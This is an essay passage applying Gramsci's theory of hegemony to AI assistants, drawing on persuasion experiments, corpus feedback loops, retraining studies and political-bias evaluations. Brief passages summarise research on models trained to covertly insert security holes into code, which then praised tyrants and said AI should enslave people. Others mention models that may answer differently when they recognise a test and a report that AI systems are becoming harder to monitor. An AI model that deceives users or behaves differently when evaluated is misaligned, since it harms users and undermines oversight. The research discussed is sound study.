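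In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive newer models and people were. The people included champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its advantage over them.

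Most of the effect wears off, however.

| Experiment | Immediate effect of AI | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Opinions moved towards the AI's position | 36% to 42% of the effect after one month |
| Support for election candidates, 2025 | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third after one month |
| British policies, 2026 | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
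| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity, 2026 | 21.3 points | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

The candidate figures come from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments by Lin and colleagues. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which is seldom true of someone who asks for help with a letter.

One conversation can hardly establish a new common sense if its effect is less than two points after most of a year. Gramsci didn't think a single sermon or newspaper article could either. He stressed repetition, and many people consult an assistant every day. None of these experiments followed people who heard the same norm from the same assistant for years, so daily use could have a much larger effect, or people could learn to ignore the norm.

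### Signing without believing

Persuading people to act is different from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the strategies that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign.

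The correlation between the two effects across the eight strategies was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. That alone is weak evidence, because there were only eight strategies and all of them won a similar share of signatures. But the two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. A company that counts how many users send the assistant's draft is measuring something like signatures, and that count could rise without anyone's view of family duty changing.

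Hegemony also requires people to accept norms that serve someone else's position and may harm their own. These experiments show only that AI can shift people away from their party's views. A Democrat who cuts an imaginary city's education budget loses nothing, and the charity experiment cost participants at most a pound, which went to Save the Children. A better test would measure whether an assistant can persuade warehouse workers that they don't need a union, and whether they still think so after the next pay round.

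### The dominant ideology dispute

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that subordinate groups often do not accept the ruling outlook. Medieval peasants absorbed little of the Church's official teaching, and many modern British workers rejected their employers' view of property and wealth. In their account, the dominant ideology mattered mostly within the dominant class, where, for example, it upheld the rules of marriage and inheritance that kept land in a family. Everyone else complied because they had to earn a living, a pressure Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations.

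James Scott argued that silence can hide disagreement, drawing partly on fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. Combine harvesters were taking away the poor villagers' work. The poor were polite to the richer farmers in public but mocked them in private, and some stole grain or worked slowly. Scott later called such private talk a "hidden transcript". He rejected the idea that the poor believed their position was just, though he allowed that people may come to see an arrangement as unavoidable.

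On this view, much of what looks like users adopting an assistant's norms could be politeness. An Indian employee who accepts an American phrasing in a leave request may be writing the way she thinks her boss wants, without changing her opinion of bosses. Participants in experiments may likewise tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that, in their own results, politeness would be unlikely to last for months, but this applies only to the small part of the effect that did last.

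A follower of Gramsci can reply that Gramsci never expected wholehearted belief. A worker with a contradictory consciousness can grumble and pilfer for decades without developing a rival idea of how things should be run. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's account of the dominant class can also support this reply. A leading group needs managers, teachers and officials to share its outlook, so an ideology that mainly convinces them is still important to its leadership. For AI, this would mean that an assistant's influence matters most among educated users who already half agree with it.

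If this reply counts belief as active consent and private disbelief as passive consent, nobody can ever refuse. A defender of the theory should therefore say in advance what would count as refusal. One reasonable rule is that people who reject a norm in private, and drop it as soon as they can do so without penalty, were complying without consenting. People who complain about the norm but can't imagine a workable alternative are consenting passively. By this rule, Scott's villagers mostly refused, since they had a clear idea of what the rich owed the poor.

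### Dominant, negotiated and oppositional readings

In his essay *Encoding/Decoding*, first written in 1973, Stuart Hall, a British cultural theorist who drew heavily on Gramsci, described three ways a viewer can respond to a television programme. A viewer with a dominant reading takes the message as its makers intended. In a negotiated reading, the viewer accepts the general principle but makes exceptions for his own situation. Hall's example is a worker who agrees that everyone must accept lower pay to fight inflation, yet is willing to strike for a rise at his own factory. In an oppositional reading, the viewer understands the intended message but interprets it through a rival framework, hearing "class interest" whenever someone says "national interest".

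| Reading | What the daughter might do | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | She sends the draft and sees only tact in it. | Months later, she gives a friend the same advice. |
| Negotiated | She agrees that adults have their own lives, but adds an apology and offers to come home for the winter. | She makes similar exceptions in other family decisions. |
| Oppositional | She sees the draft as one culture's idea of a family and writes her own letter. | She can say what the draft assumed and what she believes instead. |

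Behaviour alone is a poor guide to how users read an assistant's suggestions. About a quarter of the people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' assistants accepted no suggestions, but some of them may have agreed with the assistant but preferred their own words. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%. These changes could be negotiation with the assistant's norms or ordinary editing.

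In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) selected 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as rent control, and had GPT-4.1 argue for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in opinion by 28% compared with no warning. The people who read it wrote more and argued more in their replies to the model, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed it. Most of the change in opinion remained, so most of the arguing accompanied a negotiated reading rather than an oppositional one.

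Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that noticing a model's bias protected people from it. Their sample was small, and they asked about bias only after the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants knew from the start which side the model supposedly favored, which gave them a basis for arguing back. The draft to the parents gives the daughter no such basis. The rent control question also affects users' interests more directly than most, since some tenants would lose money if the policy ended. Comparing tenants with landlords would show whether having something at stake makes people harder to persuade.

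### When answers become training text

Users' responses also affect later models, because developers collect new text from a web that now contains assistants' answers. In the earlier example, 70% of replies put the asker's own life first, 25% suggest sharing the care and 5% put duty first. Suppose that each new model learns these shares exactly and answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the most common reply even more common, and that its answers then enter the next corpus. The table shows how the share of replies that put duty first would change.

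| Corpus | If people write half of each new corpus | If models write all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% |
| After one round | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| After two rounds | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| After three rounds | 2.5% | Practically none |

The minority view disappears almost at once when models write everything, but its share settles at about 2.5% when people write half, because human writers keep putting it back. If those writers adopt the assistant's norm, their half of the corpus shifts too, so the long-run effect of the loop depends on how far people adopt that norm.

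A second loop runs through opinions rather than text. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each make their own observations of some unknown quantity and also consult an AI. The AI forms its belief from theirs, but each person treats it as independent evidence and so counts the group's opinions twice. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If everyone's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by (*N* − 1)λ₁, and each person's then rises by a further

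(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh old opinions and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence in old opinions grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates steadily, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. Qiu and colleagues note that lock-in still isn't certain in large populations, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

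Which belief the group becomes certain of depends on chance in the early observations. The model therefore describes entrenchment without a leader, which is not hegemony. To represent hegemony, it would have to give some people's beliefs more weight than others', as a corpus does when one group wrote most of it. A norm about family duty also has no true value for observations to reveal, so "lock-in" would mean only that people's experience no longer changes their answer.

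Evidence for the loop is thin. Qiu and colleagues simulated it with 100 agents and an authority, all played by a small GPT model, and in every run the agents moved to one extreme of a disputed question. This shows how copies of one model behave when told to consult an authority. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested people, who judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, and a biased AI made their own judgements more biased. But people may defer to an AI more readily on this task than on questions about their parents.

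Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on the three dates when the service switched to a newer version. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The researchers don't know the cause. A new version may have attracted different tasks, and what people ask a chatbot to write isn't necessarily what they believe.

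### Less variety or one group's norms

Even a clear fall in variety would not show that any group had gained. If assistants led everyone to write emails of the same length in the same friendly tone, no group's position would be more secure. One group's norms can also spread while another kind of variety increases. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians who wrote unaided repeated words more than Americans did. With AI suggestions, the Indians' vocabulary became more varied and the difference between the two countries disappeared.

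The evidence that writing has become less varied is fairly strong. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* cites studies that found less variation in style on Reddit and in scientific writing as the use of language models spread. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions made essays from the same country more alike, by about the same amount in each of the two countries studied.

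There is less evidence that one group's norms are becoming entrenched. The same review argues that writing is converging on the habits of English-speaking and well-off people rather than on a neutral middle. It cites a study in which AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants. That study examined what models write, which may differ from what applicants come to value.

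Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions brought Indians' essays closer to Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays closer to Indians' by 0.12. The difference is in the direction the hegemony argument predicts, but it is small. It is also less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because the researchers compared every Indian essay with every American one on the same topic, so each essay counted many times.

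After the writing tasks, the participants filled in a questionnaire about ten values, including tradition and conformity. Agarwal and colleagues used it to check that the Indians and Americans differed. Comparing the answers of the Indians who had received suggestions with those of the Indians who had not would be a first test of whether the assistant had changed their values as well as their essays, though after four short tasks any difference would probably be tiny.

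## Counter-hegemony: re-education of people and retraining of models

Gramsci thought a movement needed years, and its own schools, newspapers and associations, to replace a society's common sense. Later writers call this process counter-hegemony. On Gramsci's view, four short writing tasks could hardly change anyone's values. A developer can retrain an assistant in days, but people and models change in different ways, so retraining may not be a quicker route to the same end.

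### How people change their common sense

The war of position, Gramsci's slow struggle for influence inside such institutions, demands "enormous sacrifices" from huge numbers of people, according to a note in the *Gramsci Reader*. Gramsci described it as two sides besieging each other. The rulers respond by tightening their controls and reinforcing their own institutions. A movement therefore has to find out which institutions its opponents depend on, and these differ between countries. He thought the effort worthwhile because a war of position, once won, is won for good.

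Most of the work inside those institutions is teaching. Gramsci set two requirements for it in his 1932 essay on common sense. The movement must keep repeating its arguments, in different words each time. It must also keep raising people's intellectual level until they produce intellectuals of their own, who stay in contact with the people they came from. He thought only the second really changes the outlook of an age.

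Gramsci's example of failure was the People's Universities, which offered classes to Italian workers. The workers were keen, but the teachers had no coherent outlook and no organisation behind them. He compared the teachers to merchants who traded second-rate goods for gold. The Catholic Church was better at keeping scholars and peasants together, but it did so by holding the scholars back, whereas Gramsci wanted to bring the peasants up.

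Teaching of this kind starts from good sense, the sound part of what people already think. Campaigners for publicly funded care might begin by agreeing with the parents of the woman who won't move home that old people need looking after, and then ask why she should be the one to do it. Gramsci wrote that most people take up new ideas only in "strange and weird combinations" with old ones, so the parents probably wouldn't exchange one view for the other. They might come to want a state carer and still expect their daughter, and not their son, to arrange it.

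Gramsci thought argument played a small part in changing people's beliefs. A well-reasoned case can persuade someone who has already lost faith in the old view. Other people trust their group and assume that somebody in it could answer the objections. New convictions are therefore fragile, especially when they conflict with the interests of the ruling classes. Even old convictions have to be maintained, and Gramsci wrote that the Church suffered "incalculable" losses when the French Revolution cut it off from its congregations.

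The learner also has to do some of the work. Gramsci wrote in *On Education* (1949) that a pupil is not "a passive and mechanical recipient, a gramophone record". He defended the drudgery of Latin grammar because he thought children acquire precision and concentration only through repetition. In the last years of school, though, he wanted the teacher to become a "friendly guide". He thought a pupil who works out an old truth unaided has created something, because the same method could lead to new truths.

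### Whether this education is illiberal

The essay on education also gives Gramsci's critics some of their strongest evidence, since it refers to the State's duty to "mould" the new generations. The party that was to lead adults' re-education sounds at least as strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gramsci wanted its leaders to have great "centralising and disciplinary powers", and its members could debate a decision before it was made but had to obey it afterwards. The encyclopedia calls this "not a particularly liberal conception" of politics but adds that some readers find the basis of a radical democracy in it.

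Those readers also have evidence for their view. In the *Gramsci Reader*, Gramsci writes that every teacher is a pupil and every pupil a teacher, and that this relationship needs freedom of thought and of the press. He wanted organisations to rest on active consent, and compared them to an orchestra, which sounds dreadful in rehearsal before it can play as one. He proposed a single school for all classes to produce people capable of ruling, "or controlling those who rule".

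These passages show that he valued disagreement before a decision. They don't protect anyone who still disagrees afterwards, or explain who could overrule the party about which parts of common sense are sound. The charge therefore seems fair against his party, but less so against his school. A developer who retrains an assistant to spread a better common sense is open to the same charge and has a weaker defence, because most users have no meeting where they can object beforehand.

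### Where retraining resembles teaching

| Gramsci's step | Nearest counterpart in retraining | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Start from what people already believe | Developers fine-tune a pretrained model instead of starting from nothing. | Partial, since they need not look for anything sound in its earlier norms. |
| Repeat the argument in new words | The training set contains many examples of one norm in different wordings. | Close |
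| Expect new ideas to mix with old ones | The model follows the new norm in some contexts and the old one in others. | Close |
| Have pupils work things out | The model tries several answers, and training reinforces those that score well. | Weak, since someone else sets the score. |
| Let daily life test the idea | None | |
| Learn from the pupils | Developers read users' complaints. | Weak, since they can ignore them. |

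The most striking likeness between re-educated people and retrained models is that both mix old and new attitudes, as Gramsci observed in people. GPT-3.5, for example, made newly favourable statements about African Americans but kept an old prejudice against their dialect.

The pupil's own activity is harder to reproduce in model training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out its own answers. When software can check the result, as in mathematics, the model may find methods that nobody showed it, which comes close to Gramsci's ideal pupil. But software can't check an answer about what a daughter owes her parents, so the score has to come from labellers, a reward model or written rules. A person can also try a new idea at work or at home and drop it if it proves useless, whereas a deployed model has no stake in whether its advice works, and only a developer can change its training.

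### Marxist text and political fine-tuning

Kronlund-Drouault tried a literal form of re-education by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Trotskyist writings. He then measured the distances between the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words in the model. Words whose vectors are closer together should be closer in meaning.

| Pair of words | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
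| Communism and authoritarianism | 1,523 | 5,345 |
| Fascism and capitalism | 2,199 | 385 |
| Stalin and Marx | 1,984 | 2,249 |

All three changes are in the direction a Trotskyist would favour, but they are very weak evidence. Kronlund-Drouault himself describes the words as "cherry-picked", and further training on any text would move some words closer together and others apart. The vectors that GPT-2 stores for words are normally only a few units long, so distances in the thousands must be on some other scale. Above all, the distance between two words doesn't show how the model would answer a question about Stalin. A proper test would involve choosing the word pairs in advance, training a second copy on the same amount of conservative or liberal writing, repeating both runs and comparing the models' answers.

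Other experiments had such controls. For example, Waight and colleagues trained models on Chinese state news, Liu and colleagues used partisan answers, and *Value Drifts* used opposed pairs of answers. Together, these experiments leave little doubt that retraining can change a model's politics.

Kronlund-Drouault suspects that training on preferred and rejected answers changes a model only on the surface, "like a role-play prompt". Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that a prompt could override leanings more easily when the model had acquired them late in training, but this suggests that the order of training matters as well as the method.

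People outside the company have a much slower way to change a model's norms. In the earlier example, 5% of the replies in a corpus put duty to one's parents first. To raise that share to 20%, campaigners would have to add about 19 such replies for every 100 already there, and all of them would have to survive the filters. This would be a war of position in the corpus, and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network may be fighting one. The model's owner already holds the position that the campaigners are trying to reach, and may need only a few thousand examples to change the model by fine-tuning.

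### Whether models return to their pretrained norms

A quick conversion may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, which means that after fine-tuning they tend to spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program for compressing text, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set of size *N*₁ and a small fine-tuning set of size *N*₂, and then has to learn a little new text as well. Its fit to both older sets gets worse, roughly in the proportion

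loss of fit to the small set / loss of fit to the large set ≈ *N*₁ / *N*₂.

If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning set, the new text damages what the model learned in fine-tuning about a thousand times more than what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull.

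The derivation assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes the model compresses all the text together. But developers train models on text in sequence, and late text often has more influence than its volume suggests, so the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice.

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on sets of example answers and saved a copy of each after one third, two thirds and all of the training. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The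 earlier copies' answers may also have been easier for any model to predict.

The second experiment is closer to re-education. The researchers trained Llama 2 and a small Gemma model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more of the good examples did better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. In every case the decline slowed after the initial drop. The effect was stronger in larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen and in copies of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

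But the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so these models may have been learning new behavior as much as returning to old behavior. A second round on neutral text would distinguish the two. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which fit their account better. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have written move a model back toward its earlier behavior much more than others do. A developer could then protect earlier training by choosing later examples carefully.

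None of this work concerned political or family norms, and the evidence on political norms is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some partisan leanings survived a second round of training and others did not. So pretraining has a strong influence, but later training sometimes overrides it.

A retrained model's reversion to its old norms looks like the fragility that Gramsci saw in people's new convictions, but the causes are different. People slip back because their relatives, employers and newspapers keep repeating the old view. A fine-tuned model's new norm may fail under an unusual prompt, but it won't wear off with time if nobody trains the model further. An owner who retrains a model therefore needs much less patience than a movement that teaches people.

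### Emergent misalignment as distance from a norm

Some researchers suspect that emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned on a narrow task spreads to other tasks, depends on a single direction in a model's internal numbers, nicknamed an "evil vector". Kronlund-Drouault proposes in the revised version of his paper that this direction measures "fitness relative to a specific cultural hegemony". On this reading, a model that breaks one of the dominant culture's rules moves away from all of them at once.

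This view has some merit. A model most likely learns to associate careless code with cruelty from a corpus in which the same people condemn both. A corpus from a society with different taboos might group them differently.

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which Kronlund-Drouault cites, suggests a simpler reading. They trained models to put security holes into code without telling the user. When asked about other things, the models sometimes praised tyrants or said that AI should enslave people. The bad behaviour did not spread when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as faulty in both cases, so the deception seems to have made the difference. Nearly every society condemns cheating someone who has asked for help, and people have good reasons of their own to condemn it, whoever leads them.

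Researchers could test the proposal by training a model on text that departs from the dominant norm without harming anyone, such as advice that puts duty to parents first. The model should start to misbehave in unrelated areas if distance from a hegemonic norm is what spreads, but only give more dutiful advice if it is harmful intent. Kronlund-Drouault's Trotskyist models would also be good subjects for this test. Unless such a test supports the Gramscian reading, there is little reason to prefer it.

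### Models that communities build

Retraining someone else's model leaves its owner in control. Zuckerman therefore looks to institutions that build their own models. His main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that has broadcast in the Māori language since 1990. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, and the technologist Keoni Mahelona wanted software that could transcribe three decades of radio recordings. Mahelona first explained to gatherings of elders how machine learning works and asked for their consent. Te Hiku then held a contest in which canoe-racing teams competed to record the most phrases.

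In ten days, 2,500 people recorded 300 hours of speech in about 200,000 labelled snippets. According to Zuckerman, the resulting model transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. An app built on the same work lets learners check their pronunciation against elders' voices. Much of this matches Gramsci's account of re-education. The organisers came from the community or worked closely with it, they used institutions people already belonged to, and the volunteers can keep correcting the model's mistakes.

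A transcription model gives no advice, however, so it offers no rival view of what children owe their parents. Zuckerman thinks the Māori recordings could one day be used to train a small language model, but are probably too few for a large one built by current methods. He also mentions Apertus, an open Swiss language model built with particular attention to Romansh and Swiss German. About 40% of its training data is non-English, a high share for the industry. That makes it more useful to people who speak those languages, but it doesn't determine whose norms its answers reflect, since a Romansh page can contain the same advice about setting boundaries as an English one.

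Gramsci might also have had doubts about a model that only preserved a community's outlook. Zuckerman points out that Gramsci wrote to his mother from prison asking for Sardinian sayings and the words of folk songs. Yet in *On Education* Gramsci praised the old primary school for combating folklore with science and civic rights. He would probably have wanted the community to record its common sense and also to argue about it, including the assumption that daughters do the caring. A community model contributes to counter-hegemony when its makers use it for that argument and look for allies who speak other languages.

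### Passive revolution

Companies can also add other viewpoints to their own assistants. An assistant might offer the daughter three drafts, one that puts her own life first, one that proposes sharing the care and one that puts her duty first. She would at least see that she had a choice. But Gramsci used the term "passive revolution" for change that answers a demand and leaves the same people in charge.

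Gramsci developed the idea of passive revolution, borrowed from the historian Vincenzo Cuoco, to explain how Italy's Moderates unified the country without land reform. In the *Gramsci Reader*, he describes how Europe's rulers after Napoleon met the demands of the French Revolution "by small doses, legally". The old landowning classes kept their position, and ordinary people never gained the political experience that the French had gained in their revolution. The Moderates also absorbed their opponents' ablest leaders one by one. Gramsci called this transformism and said it beheaded the opposition. In a passive revolution, a leading group's concessions also stop the other side from organising.

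Public input into a model's rules shows how hard such cases are to judge. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's staff turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but later added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the version for Claude 3.

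"Consultation" describes this better than "passive revolution", even though it was a small dose and the company chose the participants, edited the text and decided what to keep. Gramsci wrote that a passive revolution presupposes "a vigorous antithesis", an opposing force strong enough to be worth absorbing. No movement had demanded a public constitution, and the participants dispersed after voting online. "Consultation" is also the better word for most settings that let users pick a personality or a point of view.

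Where an organised group does make demands, three observations would help to tell absorption from a real shift in control.

| What to watch | Passive revolution | Counter-hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| The group demands something that would cost the owner money or control. | The owner refuses, or grants a harmless part of it. | The group wins it, or builds it without the owner. |
| The owner withdraws the new feature. | The alternative disappears. | The group still has the data, the model and people who can run them. |
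| The owner offers jobs or advisory posts to the group's ablest members. | They accept, and the group fades. | They stay answerable to the group, and others learn to do their work. |

By Zuckerman's account, Te Hiku would do well on the second of these, because the community built its own tools and collected the recordings itself. The first does not yet apply to it, because its Māori transcription model takes nothing from OpenAI or Google. The three drafts for the daughter would fail the second, because the company could remove two of them in its next update.

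The costly demand is the most informative of the three, but an investigator has to name it in advance. Otherwise, a determined critic can describe any gain as a concession that left the essentials alone. Gramsci himself warned that the idea of passive revolution can lead to fatalism. For an assistant that advises families, one suitable demand would be that the company let outside groups read the example answers about parents and children and replace some of them, even if its paying customers prefer the old ones.

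## Measuring which norms an assistant takes for granted

An outside group that replaced some of a company's example answers about parents and children would want to know whether the assistant still assumed that a daughter's independence comes first. Researchers have mostly measured how closely a model's answers to survey questions match people's answers, which is easier to do.

### Agreement with surveys

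The best-known score comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, on subjects ranging from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they compared the share of people who chose each option with the probability a model gave it. The score is the average, over all the questions, of

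1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of options and *W* is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of steps along the scale by which one would have to move the answers to turn one set of shares into the other. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Unlike simpler measures, it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that answers "not at all".

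Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% across four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a model splits 10, 20, 30 and 40%. For ordered options, *W* is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. After the first three options, the running totals are 40, 70 and 90% for the people and 10, 30 and 60% for the model. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so *W* is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Two other models would compare with the same people as follows.

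| The model's answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 and 40% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "strongly agree", people's most common answer | 1 | 0.67 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A model that reverses public opinion thus scores the same as one that always gives the most popular answer, and a model that picks at random beats both. The study found a similar pattern. An early OpenAI model called ada, trained only on internet text, scored about 0.8 with every political group, while its successor text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.66 with very conservative Americans and 0.72 with liberals. But text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, which lowers the score against any group whose members disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared it with each group's most common view, it came close to liberals and moderates.

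OpenAI's models trained on feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people, which roughly matches what the company had reported about its labellers. The researchers warned against concluding more than that, because OpenAI had not published who labelled answers for its products.

Closeness can also mislead in comparisons between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. A country whose people give middling answers will look well represented, even if the model has learned nothing about it. The study therefore also examines how far a model's answers for each country differ from the global average.

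### Why one model gets different results

A model's position also depends on how researchers ask. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined a popular 62-proposition questionnaire that offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they found had forced models to choose one of the four. When not forced to choose, all ten models they tested often gave some other reply, usually adding that an AI has no personal opinions.

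Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of a proposition, rather than asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved its position on the test's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a model from Mistral did so on 23. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent.

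*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the same questionnaire as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites research in which models' bias had the same direction across different questionnaires. This is compatible with the wording experiment, where both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the researchers phrased the question. A questionnaire can therefore show the direction of a model's bias, but it does not reliably measure its size.

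In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared such effects with real differences between countries. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. With one prompt that told models to answer as someone from a particular country, their answers were on average six times as far from people's as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. A prompt that software had tuned on real survey answers reduced this ratio to about two, so a poll from another country would usually still be a better guide to a country's opinions than a model answering as someone from there.

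Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They found a similar ranking on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They attribute the ranking to the forced choice. This is probably a sound objection to a strong claim about "deeply ingrained" bias, but a neutral answer is also the safe reply for a model trained to treat people equally, and it could hide a weak leaning.

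One remedy is to ask each question in many ways. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) puts World Values Survey questions to models in sets of paraphrases and compares the spread of answers with the spread in each country. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses writing tasks instead of survey questions. It combines 212 political issues, each worded in three ways, with 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about", all drawn from real conversations with chatbots, for a total of 2.49 million requests. With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the issues. Each result rests on a thousand or more templates, so no single phrase can determine it.

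Realistic requests may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models who was putting political questions to them, the models usually guessed a researcher or pollster. A model that treats a request as a fairness test may mention more points of view than it would when helping someone write a letter. An auditor can check a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but this check may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

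### What developers test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each approached from five political angles. The topics include parenting and gender roles, and one of the neutral questions is "Are young moms happy?" GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
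- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored no worse than 0.107 and 0.138 respectively. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI then graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any political bias.

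That estimate is so low partly because few users ask slanted political questions, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a user asked for help with a letter to their parents, the response would probably count as unbiased whatever norms it reflected. One-sided coverage is the fault closest to an unmarked norm, but it applies only where the grader already recognises several legitimate views. A grader that takes a norm for granted will therefore not penalise a response for omitting the alternatives.

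Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposite sides of American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether both requests got equally good help, whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

| Model | Equally good help | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
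| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for equal help and GPT-5 scored 89%. Small differences between models mean little because Anthropic ran some with their system prompts and others without. The gap between the two columns is more interesting because it shows that an assistant can help Democrats and Republicans equally well while seldom telling either that other people disagree. If both parties assume that grown children may live where they like, comparing the parties can't detect that norm.

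### Counting unmarked norms

These tests mostly measure which side an assistant takes and how strongly, but Gramsci's idea of common sense concerns whether people see a position as one of several. A survey can't measure this, because its questions list the alternatives. If a researcher asks whether an adult's own plans or her parents' needs should come first, the researcher can't learn whether the assistant would have overlooked one of them.

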